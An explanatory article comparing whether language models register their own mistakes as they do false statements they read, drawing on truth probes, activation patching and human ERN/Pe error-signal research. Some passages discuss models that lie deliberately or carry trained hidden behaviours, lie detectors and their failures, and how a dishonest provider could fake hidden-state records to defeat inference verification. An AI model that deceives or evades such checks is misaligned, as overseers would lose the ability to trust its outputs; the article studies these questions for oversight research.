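# Does a language model detect its own mistakes the way it recognises false statements it reads?

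## How does a model's own mistake differ from a false statement it reads?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. It also reads the text people give it, and writing itself involves a good deal of reading. A false sentence may come from a user or from the model's own answer. Researchers have found patterns inside these networks that separate true sentences from false ones, often by feeding the network sentences that people or scripts had written. This does not show that the same patterns respond when the model itself makes the mistake. Neuroscientists face a related question about two brain responses to a person's own errors, the early error-related negativity (ERN) and the later error positivity (Pe).

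### How a model reads its own output

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a series of layers that each revise it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and the 70-billion-parameter version has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers (Xiao and Zhu, 2025, *Foundations of Large Language Models*).

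In these models, a mechanism called attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a token's hidden state can depend only on that token and those before it. In the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the hidden states over "Australia" would be the same if the last word were "Canberra". "Sydney" is therefore the earliest point at which the hidden states can reflect that the sentence is false.

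The model uses the output of its last layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" it gives 90% to "Canberra" and 6% to "Sydney". A separate step then picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while sampling draws at random according to the probabilities. If sampling picks "Sydney", the software appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer sequence. "Sydney" now enters the first layer as input, exactly as a word from a user would. The software stores some intermediate results for the earlier tokens to save time, but this does not change what the network computes.

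The random draw happens outside the network. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that most current systems use, in which the software adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If an unlucky draw lands on "Sydney", the hidden states up to that point are the same ones that would have preceded "Canberra", and the network can respond to the draw only by reading the result. When greedy decoding produces "Sydney", by contrast, the hidden state over "is" already favours the wrong answer.

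### The same tokens give the same hidden states

Suppose a model answers a question with the Sydney sentence. A researcher then types the same answer into the model's turn after the same question and has the model read the whole conversation. If the weights (the numbers fixed by training) and the token sequence are the same, including the markers that show whose turn it is, then the hidden states are the same too, because they depend on the weights and the tokens, not on who wrote the tokens. Karvonen and colleagues note that the mathematical operations are identical even though a model can read many tokens in parallel but generates them one at a time.

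In practice the match is close but not exact, because computers round numbers. Rounding makes the sum of a long list depend slightly on the order of addition, which varies with the hardware and with how many other requests the system is handling. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how the same prompt can produce different text depending on whether the system processes it alone or in a batch, even under greedy decoding. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, rounding can change which one the model picks. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows this happening, and shows that the variation almost disappears when the computer keeps more digits. The effect can be large over a long text. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 greedy runs of one input through one of Alibaba's large Qwen models gave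 80 different outputs. But this noise comes from the system running the model and doesn't indicate who wrote the text.

The same fact caused a practical problem for Karvonen and colleagues, who wanted to check that a company selling access to a model had run it properly. One family of methods compares a compressed record of the company's hidden states with those of a trusted copy. A dishonest company could defeat these methods by writing any text it liked, running the model over it and submitting the resulting hidden states. The trusted copy would produce matching states from the same text, even though the model had not generated it.

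The condition requires identical tokens, though, and identical wording doesn't guarantee them. A chat program may delete the model's private reasoning before the next turn, and pasted text may split into different tokens. Moving the sentence from the model's turn to the user's changes the turn markers, which changes the hidden states and possibly how severely the model judges the sentence.

A model's own errors therefore differ from errors that someone else inserts in which texts each group contains. A model with the invented probabilities above would write "Sydney" in about six of every hundred samples, and "Nairobi" perhaps once in ten million. A researcher who builds a test set by pairing countries with random cities may include "Nairobi" as often as "Sydney". The model's own errors are wrong continuations that were probable enough to be sampled, while inserted errors can also include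 ones the model would almost never produce.

This difference leaves evidence in the hidden states. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found an internal representation of surprise, meaning how improbable the latest token was under the model's previous prediction. They also had five models read their own and one another's answers, and every model was more confident in its next-token predictions when the answers were its own. A detector could use such evidence to guess authorship, but only from the text, so an outsider who typed exactly what the model was about to write would produce the same evidence.

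Researchers call text on-policy when the model generated it and off-policy when it came from another source. Off-policy text is easy to collect for building detectors, but *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) lists training on it among the known reasons detectors fail on new data.

### One false sentence in five cases

The Sydney sentence can arise in at least five ways, and a detector would need to pick up something different in each case. In the table, "learned" means the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards another one.

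| Case | How the sentence arises | What the model has learned | What a detector would have to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| False input statement | A user writes it in the user's turn | Canberra | A conflict between the sentence and what the model has learned |
| Inserted error | Someone else writes it in the model's turn | Canberra | The same conflict, and, to call the text foreign, that the model was unlikely to write it |
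| Slip | The model generates it | Canberra | A conflict between the answer just given and knowledge that the model failed to use |
| False belief | The model generates it | Sydney | That the model's knowledge is weak or wrong, which may take an outside source |
| Deliberate falsehood | The model generates it under an instruction or a trained tendency to mislead | Canberra | The conflict, and that the model is working towards the false answer |

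The first two cases are the easiest to create in a laboratory, because the researcher writes the false sentence and knows it is false. An inserted error (researchers often call the inserted text a "prefill") can stand in for a mistake the model makes itself. If the two have the same wording and follow the same question, the model's hidden states are identical, so no detector that reads only those states could tell them apart. Inserted errors fail as a substitute when the researcher chooses errors that the model would rarely make.

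Slips are common enough to study. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three models trivia questions six times each, once greedily and five times with sampling, and kept the questions on which all six answers were right. When they changed the prompt, the models got between 4% and 24% of these questions wrong, with the highest rates when the prompt contained other people's wrong answers to other questions. Even an instruction to be factual and precise caused some errors. After that instruction, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The study excluded questions that a model gets right only some of the time, where there is no clear line between a slip and ignorance, and a good share of everyday errors may well be of this kind.

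When a model holds a false belief, there may be no internal conflict to detect. If it has learned from training that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a detector that perfectly tracks what the model represents as true will label that statement true. One symptom of a false belief is that the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a self-consistent error as a wrong greedy answer whose meaning stays the same every time the model answers the question again, which they tested with 15 further samples. As models grew larger, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. However, repetition does not prove that the model holds a false belief. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, found cases where models gave wrong answers with high certainty to questions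 that they answered correctly when asked directly.

The fifth case needs a definition of lying that doesn't depend on human motives. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, and notes that ordinary usage also requires an intention to deceive. To establish what a model believes, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) samples five answers from the model in its normal role as a helpful assistant, with no incentive to lie, and treats what it consistently asserts as its default belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) similarly separates accuracy, meaning that beliefs match the facts, from honesty, meaning that statements match beliefs. The false believer in the table is honest but inaccurate, while the liar contradicts an accurate belief.

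It is hard to be sure that a given model is in the fifth case. Cooney and colleagues warn that a model playing a role may sincerely adopt the role's false view, and that a model trained to call the sky green may only have learned a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

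A lie and an honest reply can have the same wording but different hidden states when the questions before them differ. Al Zami and colleagues collected replies from a Llama model that read only "I do not know the answer." In 78 of them the model had shown elsewhere that it did know, and in 112 the denial was honest. The team's detector for whether a model knows an answer separated the two groups on two of four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth, so the difference can be present but hard to detect reliably.

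An overseer, meaning a person or program that checks a model's work, has most reason to care about the three cases that the model produces itself: slips, errors from missing knowledge, and lies. A user's false statement does harm through the model only if the model repeats it or acts on it, and by then it is part of the model's own output. The overseer can often check an input against a source, but there may be no source for checking a new mistake in a long program or a research summary. The overseer also needs to know which of the three cases has occurred, because each calls for a different response. A better prompt may repair a slip, but missing knowledge calls for an outside source or for no answer. A lie can help predict what the model will do next. Cooney and colleagues observe that a single dangerous action can be hard to distinguish from a mistake that is unlikely to recur, whereas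 evidence of a misaligned goal behind it would be stronger grounds for expecting more harm. A detector tested only on sentences written by other people has not been tested on any of these three cases.

### Tools for finding and testing a signal

The usual detector is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from hidden states. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, for example, trained probes to predict whether an answer was right from the hidden state over its key word, such as "Hartford" in a reply about the capital of Connecticut. The simplest probe is a direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, averaged the hidden states of true statements, did the same for false ones, and subtracted:

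$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

The result is a truth direction, and a new sentence scores high or low according to how far its hidden state lies along it.

A probe trained to detect truth can pass its test by tracking how expected the text is. In the plain sentences that Marks and Tegmark used, such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth and probability had a correlation of 0.85 in the largest model, so a probe trained on those sentences alone could have this flaw. They guarded against it with negated sentences, where the correlation was −0.63. The flaw would be especially damaging when testing for a model's own errors, which are both false and expected. A probe that measured surprise would flag an unexpected error like "Nairobi" but miss an expected one like "Sydney".

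A detector's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random error above a random correct answer. For example, if three errors score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three correct answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the error scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and anything below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score correct answers above errors. A detector that ranks errors well can still fail to flag them. Al Zami and colleagues report a probe that ranked one set of lies well but flagged none of them at a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

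The other number, d′ (d-prime), comes from research on human perception. It separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from a general readiness to say "error":

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. In another invented example, a cautious detector flags 84% of errors and 16% of correct answers, while a less cautious one flags 98% of errors and 50% of correct answers. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they discriminate equally well and differ only in bias. Without a measure of this kind, a model that is only reluctant to call its own answers wrong could be mistaken for one that cannot detect its errors.

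Probes and scores show that hidden states contain some information, but not whether the model uses it. Researchers can test this with activation patching, in which they copy a hidden state from one run into another and see how the output changes. Marks and Tegmark asked a Llama 2 model to label the sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false. They ran it again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", saved the hidden states, and pasted them one at a time into the Chicago run. Some of these swaps, including those at the last word of the sentence and the full stop after it, pushed the model towards "TRUE", which suggests that the model stores a summary of the sentence's truth at those two positions.

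Ablation removes something instead of replacing it. A researcher might delete the part of each hidden state that lies along the truth direction. If the model then stopped classifying the Chicago sentence as false but otherwise worked normally, it must have been relying on that direction. Steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden states to push the output one way, such as towards true answers. *HACK* used steering to test whether slips really differ from ignorance, on the reasoning that steering can bring out only what the model has already learned. Steering reduced errors by up to 22% on questions where the model had shown knowledge of the answer, and by less than 8% where it had not.

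## How does the brain register its own errors?

Neuroscientists look for internal signs of a mistake, as language model researchers do, but they can also ask the person who made it. People who make a mistake in a fast task usually know almost immediately. *The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, 2004) describes an experiment by the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt in which young adults pressed a key to report their errors in a simple choice task. They reported 79% of them, taking about 700 milliseconds each time. They were faster at correcting errors, making the right response in around 250 milliseconds. In an earlier study, some corrections came within 20 milliseconds of the error. That is too fast to be a reaction to seeing or feeling the result of the key press, so the correct response must already have been in progress.

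### The flanker task and two brain potentials

Most studies of these signals use the flanker task, in which participants see a row of letters and respond only to the middle one, for example with the left hand for H and the right hand for S. The outer letters may match the middle one (HHHHH) or call for the other hand (SSHSS). Under modest time pressure, error rates on the conflicting rows can exceed 20%, according to *Metacognition in human decision-making*.

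These errors are slips in the sense of the previous section. The participant knows the rule and can see the letter, but the hand moves before the brain has finished processing it. *Error awareness and the insula* (Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier, 2013) reports that healthy people notice 90% or more of these slips. It also warns that people often miss errors that come from misunderstanding a situation, because they are highly confident when making them. Those errors are closer to the false beliefs of the previous section, and experiments on fast key presses provide little evidence about them.

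Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record small changes in voltage while participants work. An error changes the voltage by only a microvolt or two, far less than the brain's background activity. Researchers therefore take a short stretch of the recording around each key press, align the stretches to the moment of the press, and average them. Activity unrelated to the press tends to cancel out. Suppose the background varies by 10 microvolts from trial to trial and an error lowers the voltage by 2. The effect is invisible on one trial, but averaging 100 errors reduces the background variation to about 1 microvolt, because averaging divides it by the square root of the number of trials. Researchers do the same for correct responses and compare the two averages. One drawback is that the same average can come from a moderate signal on every trial or a large signal on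 half of them.

The comparison shows two waves. The ERN is a negative deflection that begins around the time of the wrong key press, often slightly before it, and peaks within about 100 milliseconds. It is strongest over the front and middle of the scalp. The Pe is a positive deflection that appears further back on the head, roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds after the press. "Negative" and "positive" refer only to the direction of the voltage.

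Michael Falkenstein's group in Dortmund described both waves in 1990 and 1991. In 1993, William Gehring's group in Illinois reported in *A Neural System for Error Detection and Compensation* that the early wave grew when people tried hard to be accurate and shrank when they put speed first. Holroyd (2004) recalls that the wave's early start intrigued these researchers because it suggested that the brain had information about the error while the person was still making it.

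Scalp recordings alone can't show where a signal arises, since different arrangements of sources can produce the same voltages. Most evidence places the source of the ERN in the medial frontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes where the two halves of the brain face each other. *Metacognition in human decision-making* cites a study that combined EEG with brain scanning, in which the size of the ERN on single trials varied with activity only in the anterior cingulate cortex. Fu, Sajad and colleagues (2023), in *Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates*, argue for at least two sources, one in the cingulate cortex and one above it in areas that help to plan movements. The source of the Pe is less certain and probably extends over parts of the parietal and frontal lobes.

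### Three accounts of the ERN

The oldest account is that the ERN reflects a mismatch between the response a person made and the one they should have made. When the brain sends a command to the hand, it keeps a copy. It is still analysing the stimulus, and once it identifies the correct response, it can compare the two. This fits an older finding that Yeung and colleagues discuss, that people correct more of their errors when the stimulus stays on the screen longer.

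Evidence from patients suggests that the comparison uses the copy of the command, not the feeling of the finger moving. Fu and colleagues describe a patient who had no sensory feedback from the body but a largely normal ERN. But damage to certain parts of the thalamus, which they think pass the copy on to the frontal cortex, abolished the ERN and impaired error detection.

Yeung and colleagues proposed a simpler mechanism that doesn't require the brain to work out which response was right. It only has to register that two incompatible responses are active at the same time, a state they call response conflict. They simulated the flanker task with a small neural network that has one unit for each response, each inhibiting the other. Conflict is the product of the two activations, with negative values counted as zero:

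$$\text{conflict} = k \times \max(a_{\text{wrong}}, 0) \times \max(a_{\text{correct}}, 0)$$

Here k reflects how strongly the two units inhibit each other. The table uses invented activations and sets k to 1.

| Time | Error trial: wrong unit | Error trial: correct unit | Error trial: conflict | Correct trial: wrong unit | Correct trial: correct unit | Correct trial: conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
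| Before the key press | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| At the key press | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 80 ms later | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 240 ms later | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |

Up to the key press, conflict is the same on error and correct trials. After an error, the network goes on processing the letters and the correct unit becomes active while the wrong one is still fading, so their product jumps to 0.36. After a correct response, further processing only strengthens the correct unit. In the actual simulation, the difference in conflict between error and correct trials peaked 80 milliseconds after the response, close to the timing of the ERN. Conflict after the response marks an error, but it doesn't identify the right answer, because the product would be the same if the two units' activations were swapped. Yeung and colleagues showed that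 a detector based on post-response conflict could match the reliability of human participants.

Critics had raised two objections. One was that correct responses to conflicting rows should also produce an ERN, but typically don't. In the simulation, conflict on those trials occurs almost entirely before the key press, and Yeung and colleagues linked it to a different, earlier brain wave. The other objection was that the ERN is larger after errors on agreeing rows such as HHHHH, which should involve less conflict. The simulation reproduced this, because when all the letters point to the correct response, that response builds up faster after the error and overlaps more with the wrong one.

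The third account treats the ERN as a learning signal. In *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing* (2002), Holroyd and Coles connected it to the midbrain neurons that release dopamine and that respond when events turn out better or worse than expected. This difference is called a prediction error:

$$\delta = \text{outcome} - \text{expected outcome}$$

With practice, the brain learns which pairings of letter and key lead to failure, so its expectations fall as soon as one occurs, before any feedback. On this account, the ERN appears when the resulting negative signal reaches the anterior cingulate cortex. Suppose a correct response is worth 1 and an error 0. Someone who expects to be right 90% of the time has a prediction error of −0.9 after a mistake. If they expect to be right only 60% of the time on a harder stimulus, the prediction error is −0.6, so the ERN should be smaller.

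Holroyd and Coles found a smaller error-related negativity (ERN) after errors on rare stimuli, where errors are more likely. But Yeung and colleagues reproduced this result with their conflict model, so it doesn't favour either the learning account or the conflict account. An advantage of the learning account is that it also explains a similar negative wave that appears when people learn from outside feedback that they have failed.

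All three accounts require the brain to represent the correct response in some form, as Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*. If the stimulus doesn't reveal that response, there is nothing to compare with the action and no second response to compete with it.

### Error neurons

Fu and colleagues reviewed recordings of single neurons in macaque monkeys and in people with epilepsy, whose surgeons had placed fine electrodes in their brains to find where their seizures began. In both species, some neurons in the medial frontal cortex change their firing after a wrong action, with the largest change about 100 milliseconds later. The change occurs before any feedback, and its timing follows the movement, not events on the screen.

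Some error neurons fire more after errors and others fire less. In people, those that fire less made up 40% of the error neurons in the pre-supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements, and 26% in the middle part of the cingulate cortex. The size of the ERN measured inside the brain predicted how strongly error neurons fired, but not how strongly other nearby neurons did. In people, the ERN appeared after about 100 milliseconds in the pre-supplementary motor area and after about 130 milliseconds in the cingulate cortex. The cingulate may therefore receive the error signal from elsewhere, although much of the earlier work had treated it as the origin.

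These findings count against the simplest version of the learning account. In one frontal area of the macaque, error neurons were separate from the neurons that responded to gaining or losing a reward, and only the error neurons predicted the size of the ERN. In the macaque cingulate, however, many error neurons also responded when an expected reward failed to arrive, so a learning signal may be involved there. Fu and colleagues suggest recording dopamine neurons and frontal error neurons at the same time. If the dopamine neurons responded to errors first, that would support Holroyd and Coles.

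The evidence on conflict is less clear. Human neurons that respond to conflict before an action are different from those that respond to errors, so the brain can separate the two. But Yeung and colleagues attribute the ERN to conflict after the action, and the recordings don't establish how much that conflict contributes to the ERN measured at the scalp. Fu and colleagues themselves favour a mismatch account, in which neurons compare a copy of the chosen action with a prediction of the action that would have served the goal. They also report that most human error neurons respond to errors in more than one task, as one would expect of a general error detector.

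### The Pe as accumulated evidence

The leading account of the Pe treats noticing an error as a decision. After the key press, evidence that something went wrong builds up from several sources, and the person reports an error once the evidence passes a criterion. This left open whether the Pe reflects the evidence or the decision. Steinhauser and Yeung (2010), in *Decision Processes in Human Performance Monitoring*, found a way to separate the two.

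Their 16 participants judged which of two patches of black and white dots that appeared to flicker was brighter. After each answer, the word "error?" appeared and they could press a key to report a mistake. In one condition they lost 10 points for a false report and only 2 for missing an error, which favoured reporting only when they were confident. The other condition reversed the penalties, which favoured reporting even on weak evidence.

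Suppose a participant makes five errors, and the evidence for them has strengths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. With a criterion of 2, the participant reports four errors with an average strength of 3.5. With a criterion of 4, the participant reports two errors with an average strength of 4.5. The average over all five errors is 3 in both cases. If the Pe reflects the evidence, reported errors should have a larger Pe when the criterion is high. If it reflects the verdict, all reported errors should have a similar Pe.

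The result fitted the evidence account. Participants reported fewer errors under the strict criterion, but the errors they did report had a larger Pe, while the ERN didn't change. Steinhauser and Yeung also trained a classifier on the pattern of voltages across the scalp, much as researchers train probes on a language model's hidden states. Its scores on single trials helped predict whether the participant would report an error.

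Later work supports the link for the Pe's timing as well as its size. Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier (2013), in *Assessing error awareness without relying on introspective judgment?*, discuss an experiment by Murphy and colleagues in which the Pe followed the moment when people reported the error more closely than the moment when they made it. Desender, Ridderinkhof and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*, argue that the Pe is the accumulation process itself. The Pe's size also varies with people's confidence in their answers, which is relevant to a later section on how a system can evaluate a choice it has already made.

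### Do people have to notice an error to produce an ERN?

In 2001 Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues reported an experiment that influenced the field for a decade. Participants did an antisaccade task, in which they had to look to the side opposite a target when it appeared. People often glance at the target by reflex and correct themselves so quickly that they don't realise they have done it. According to Klein and colleagues, an early brain signal, the ERN, was present whether or not participants noticed the wrong glance, while a later one, the Pe, appeared only when they noticed it. This suggested that the early signal was unconscious and the later one conscious.

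Other experiments gave conflicting results on whether the ERN is related to awareness of an error. Kirschner, Humann and colleagues (2020), in *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*, list seven studies that found no relation and four that found one. The count doesn't settle the question, because a study can fail to find a real difference. In many experiments, participants press a button only when they notice an error. Someone who has a vague suspicion, or too little time before the next stimulus, may not press it. The errors counted as unnoticed then include some that the person partly noticed, which makes noticed and unnoticed errors look more alike than they are.

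Such doubts led Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, to question whether the ERN on "unnoticed" errors shows unconscious detection. In their earlier experiment, which Klein and colleagues describe, participants who were confident in their judgements had a larger ERN for noticed errors than for unnoticed ones.

Experiments also differ in why people miss the error. *Distinct brain mechanisms for conscious versus subliminal error detection* (Charles, Van Opstal and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes between people not noticing their own action, being confused about which response is correct, and not seeing the stimulus. The antisaccade task produces errors of the first kind. People know where to look, so the brain has the information it needs to compare the correct eye movement with the actual one, even if they don't notice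 making it.

Charles and colleagues tested how the brain registers errors when the stimulus is invisible. A digit appeared for 16 milliseconds. A ring of letters appeared around it 16 to 100 milliseconds after its onset, making it hard to see. Participants pressed a key to say whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5, then said whether they had seen it and whether they thought their answer was wrong. Each of the two experiments had 13 usable participants.

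An ERN appeared only when participants had seen the digit. This held even when the delay before the letters was the same, so that the display was identical on seen and unseen trials. The ERN jumped in size on trials where people reported seeing the digit, rather than growing gradually as the digit became easier to see. Yet participants still judged their own errors better than chance on unseen trials, when there was no ERN. Charles and colleagues suggest that participants were using a rough, unconscious sense of how likely they were to be right.

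A follow-up by Charles (2014) helps to explain the missing ERN. From brain recordings, a classifier could identify which hand the person had used whether or not they had seen the digit, but it could identify which hand they should have used only when they had seen it. Without a usable representation of the required response, a mismatch can't arise. The results from glances and hidden digits are therefore compatible, because the ERN can occur when people don't notice their own action but seems to need a stimulus that reveals what the action should have been.

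Even when the stimulus is visible, the answer can depend on the method of analysis. In *Error-related negativity and error awareness in a Go/No-go task* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2020), 31 participants had to press a key for most of the colour words they saw, but hold back when a word repeated or its colour didn't match its meaning. They noticed 81% of their mistaken presses. The ordinary ERN averaged −1.32 microvolts for noticed errors and −1.09 for unnoticed ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The average for correct presses was 0.24 microvolts.

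Wang and colleagues then filtered the EEG to keep only theta, the slow rhythm between 4 and 8 cycles per second, which earlier work had connected with the ERN. In the filtered signal, the ERN was larger for noticed errors (−1.18 microvolts) than for unnoticed ones (−0.70). They concluded that faster activity had hidden a real relation between the ERN and awareness. The evidence for this difference was modest (p = 0.032, where values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant), and two other frequency bands showed no reliable difference. The result was much clearer for a separate measure of theta strength, which was 17% above baseline for noticed errors and 6% above it for unnoticed ones.

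A correlation like this doesn't show what causes what. *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* suggests that the process behind the ERN might help people notice errors. Dumsky and colleagues instead propose that some errors may provoke more conflict, which both makes them easier to notice and enlarges the ERN.

### Reporting an error without an ERN

Dumsky and colleagues tested whether people can notice an error when the brain has no correct response to compare it with. They used a flanker task with three keys and two letters assigned to each key. The middle letter always called for a different key from the outer letters, and participants knew that responding to the outer letters was always wrong. In a third of the trials, scrambled fragments replaced the middle letter from the start, a method called target masking.

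Suppose the outer letters are P and the middle one is hidden. A participant who presses the key for P can be sure this was an error but doesn't know which of the other two keys was right. After each response, participants said that it was correct, that it was an error, or that they were unsure. An earlier study by the same group had found a Pe without an ERN in this situation but hadn't asked participants whether they noticed their errors.

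Of the 33 participants, 21 reported these errors reliably. They identified 82% of them, about the same as the 84% they caught when the middle letter was visible. When they had pressed one of the other two keys, they correctly said they were unsure 93% of the time. The ERN was −1.75 microvolts when the middle letter stayed visible for 250 milliseconds and −0.55 when it stayed for 133. When the letter was hidden, the difference from correct responses was −0.08, indistinguishable from zero. But the Pe was 2.43 microvolts, close to its size for visible letters.

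This is good evidence that people can become aware of an error without an ERN, but it has weaknesses. The main analysis leaves out the other 12 participants, who rarely reported the hidden-letter errors even though they caught visible ones about as well as the rest. There were no correct responses to hidden letters, so Dumsky and colleagues compared the errors with correct trials from the 133-millisecond condition. When they used correct trials from the 250-millisecond condition instead, they found a small but significant negativity of −0.55 microvolts, which they attributed to differences between the two sets of correct trials. The direct test of whether the ERN and the Pe changed differently across the three conditions narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054).

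The conclusion is more credible because the earlier study had found the same separation between the waves. Dumsky and colleagues also cite supporting evidence from patients with damage to the front of the anterior cingulate cortex whose rapid error monitoring was impaired but whose ability to report errors was intact.

The hidden-letter errors also differ from ordinary slips in how people detect them. Participants could work out that they were wrong from the rule, the outer letters and the key they had pressed, and so could an onlooker with the same information. People can therefore sometimes report their own errors without privileged access to the process that produced them.

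The ERN and the Pe can vary separately, but the ERN may depend partly on awareness, and the Pe doesn't always require it. The ERN disappeared when people couldn't see the digit, and part of it may be larger when they notice the error. Dhar, Wiersema and Pourtois (2011), in *Cascade of Neural Events Leading from Error Commission to Subsequent Awareness*, found no Pe after unnoticed errors, but in the experiment by Wang and colleagues the voltage in the Pe period was almost 3 microvolts higher after unnoticed errors than after correct responses. Dumsky and colleagues measured a Pe of 1.54 microvolts when people had guessed and said they were unsure. That figure could be an average of guesses that felt wrong and guesses that felt right, or evidence of an error may have built up without becoming strong enough for people to report it.

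## Does the brain treat other people's errors and false sentences the same way?

The ERN and the Pe follow a person's own actions. The brain also responds when people read false statements, watch others press the wrong button or are told that they themselves have failed, and some of these responses look very similar to the ERN.

### False sentences and the N400

When a reader meets an unexpected word, a negative wave appears over the middle and back of the scalp and peaks about 400 milliseconds after the word. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard described this wave, the N400, in 1980, using sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks."

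False statements can also produce a larger N400. In 2004 Peter Hagoort and colleagues had Dutch participants read sentences about their country's trains, which Dutch people know are yellow. In some sentences the trains were white, which is false but makes sense, and in others they were sour, which makes no sense. Both words produced a larger N400 than "yellow", at about the same time. Readers apparently use their knowledge of the world as early as their knowledge of word meanings.

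This makes the N400 look like a detector of falsehood, but Ira Fischler and colleagues had shown in 1983 that it isn't one. They used simple sentences with and without "not":

| Sentence | Truth | N400 to the last word |
|---|---|---|
| A robin is a bird | True | Small |
| A robin is a tree | False | Large |
| A robin is not a bird | False | Small |
| A robin is not a tree | True | Large |

The N400 depended on whether the last word went with "robin", and adding "not" made no difference. Using the wave to judge truth would therefore give the wrong result for both negated sentences, but someone who tested only the first two sentences would conclude that it separates true from false. Marks and Tegmark's negated sentences guard against the same mistake in language models.

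People rarely have a reason to say that a robin is not a tree, though. In 2008 Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg tested more natural negations, such as the statement that scuba diving with proper equipment isn't very dangerous. The N400 was larger for words that made these sentences false. So the N400 tracks what a reader expects, and it tracks truth only when the context leads the reader to expect the true word.

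### Watching someone else go wrong

Hein van Schie and colleagues (2004) recorded people's brain activity while they performed a flanker task and while they watched someone else perform one. The other person's errors produced a negative wave over the front of the observer's head. It resembled the ERN but peaked about 250 milliseconds after the response, when an ERN would already be over.

The delay makes sense if an observer has to see the action first, since only the person acting has a copy of the motor command. Otherwise the two cases may have much in common. Padrao, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues (2015) point out in *Violating body movement semantics* that van Schie's observers weakly prepared the correct response, so their brains had something to compare with the action they saw. The ERN also seems to need such a comparison.

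The brain can respond similarly to errors by artificial systems. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* reviews experiments in which people dealt with errors by computers, virtual bodies and devices controlled by brain signals. Most of these experiments found at least one of the two waves that people show when they watch others make mistakes, a delayed negativity like the ERN and a later positivity like the Pe.

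### Learning of an error from feedback

With feedback, people learn about their own errors from an outside source. Unfavourable feedback produces a negative wave over the front and middle of the head, called the feedback-related negativity (FRN), roughly 200 to 350 milliseconds after it arrives. Pinet and Nozari (2020) note in *Electrophysiological correlates of monitoring in typing with and without visual feedback* that as people learn a new task, their FRN shrinks and their ERN grows.

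Holroyd and Coles's learning account explains this shift. Suppose again that a correct response is worth 1 and an error 0. A beginner who has no idea which of two keys is right expects 0.5 after pressing either, so feedback that the response was wrong produces a prediction error of −0.5. An expert's expectation falls from about 0.9 to 0 as soon as they press the wrong key, so the prediction error occurs then and the feedback produces no further error.

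Pinet and Nozari found that typists with a larger ERN also had a larger FRN (a correlation of 0.72 across 16 people), which suggests that the two waves rely on some of the same brain processes. They also cite evidence that both waves have a source in the anterior cingulate cortex, and that the FRN may have another source nearer the front of the brain.

### A virtual hand that disobeys

Padrao and colleagues tested a case between acting and watching. Their 18 participants wore a headset that showed a virtual body, or avatar, in place of their own. They did a flanker task with arrows, moving their right hand quickly to a button on the left or right, and the avatar's hand copied the movement with no noticeable delay. After 160 trials, participants reported feeling strongly that the virtual body was theirs. On 64 of the next 1,280 trials, the avatar's hand moved in the opposite direction to the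 real hand. When the real hand had moved in the correct direction, the participant saw an error that they hadn't made.

Participants made errors themselves on about 17% of trials, and these produced an ordinary ERN followed by a Pe. The avatar's errors produced no sign of an ERN, but they did produce a large negative wave over the back of the head from about 250 to 500 milliseconds after the response. Padrao and colleagues called it an N400 because its timing and position resembled those of the wave that unexpected words produce. The wave was larger in people who had felt more strongly that the virtual body was their own.

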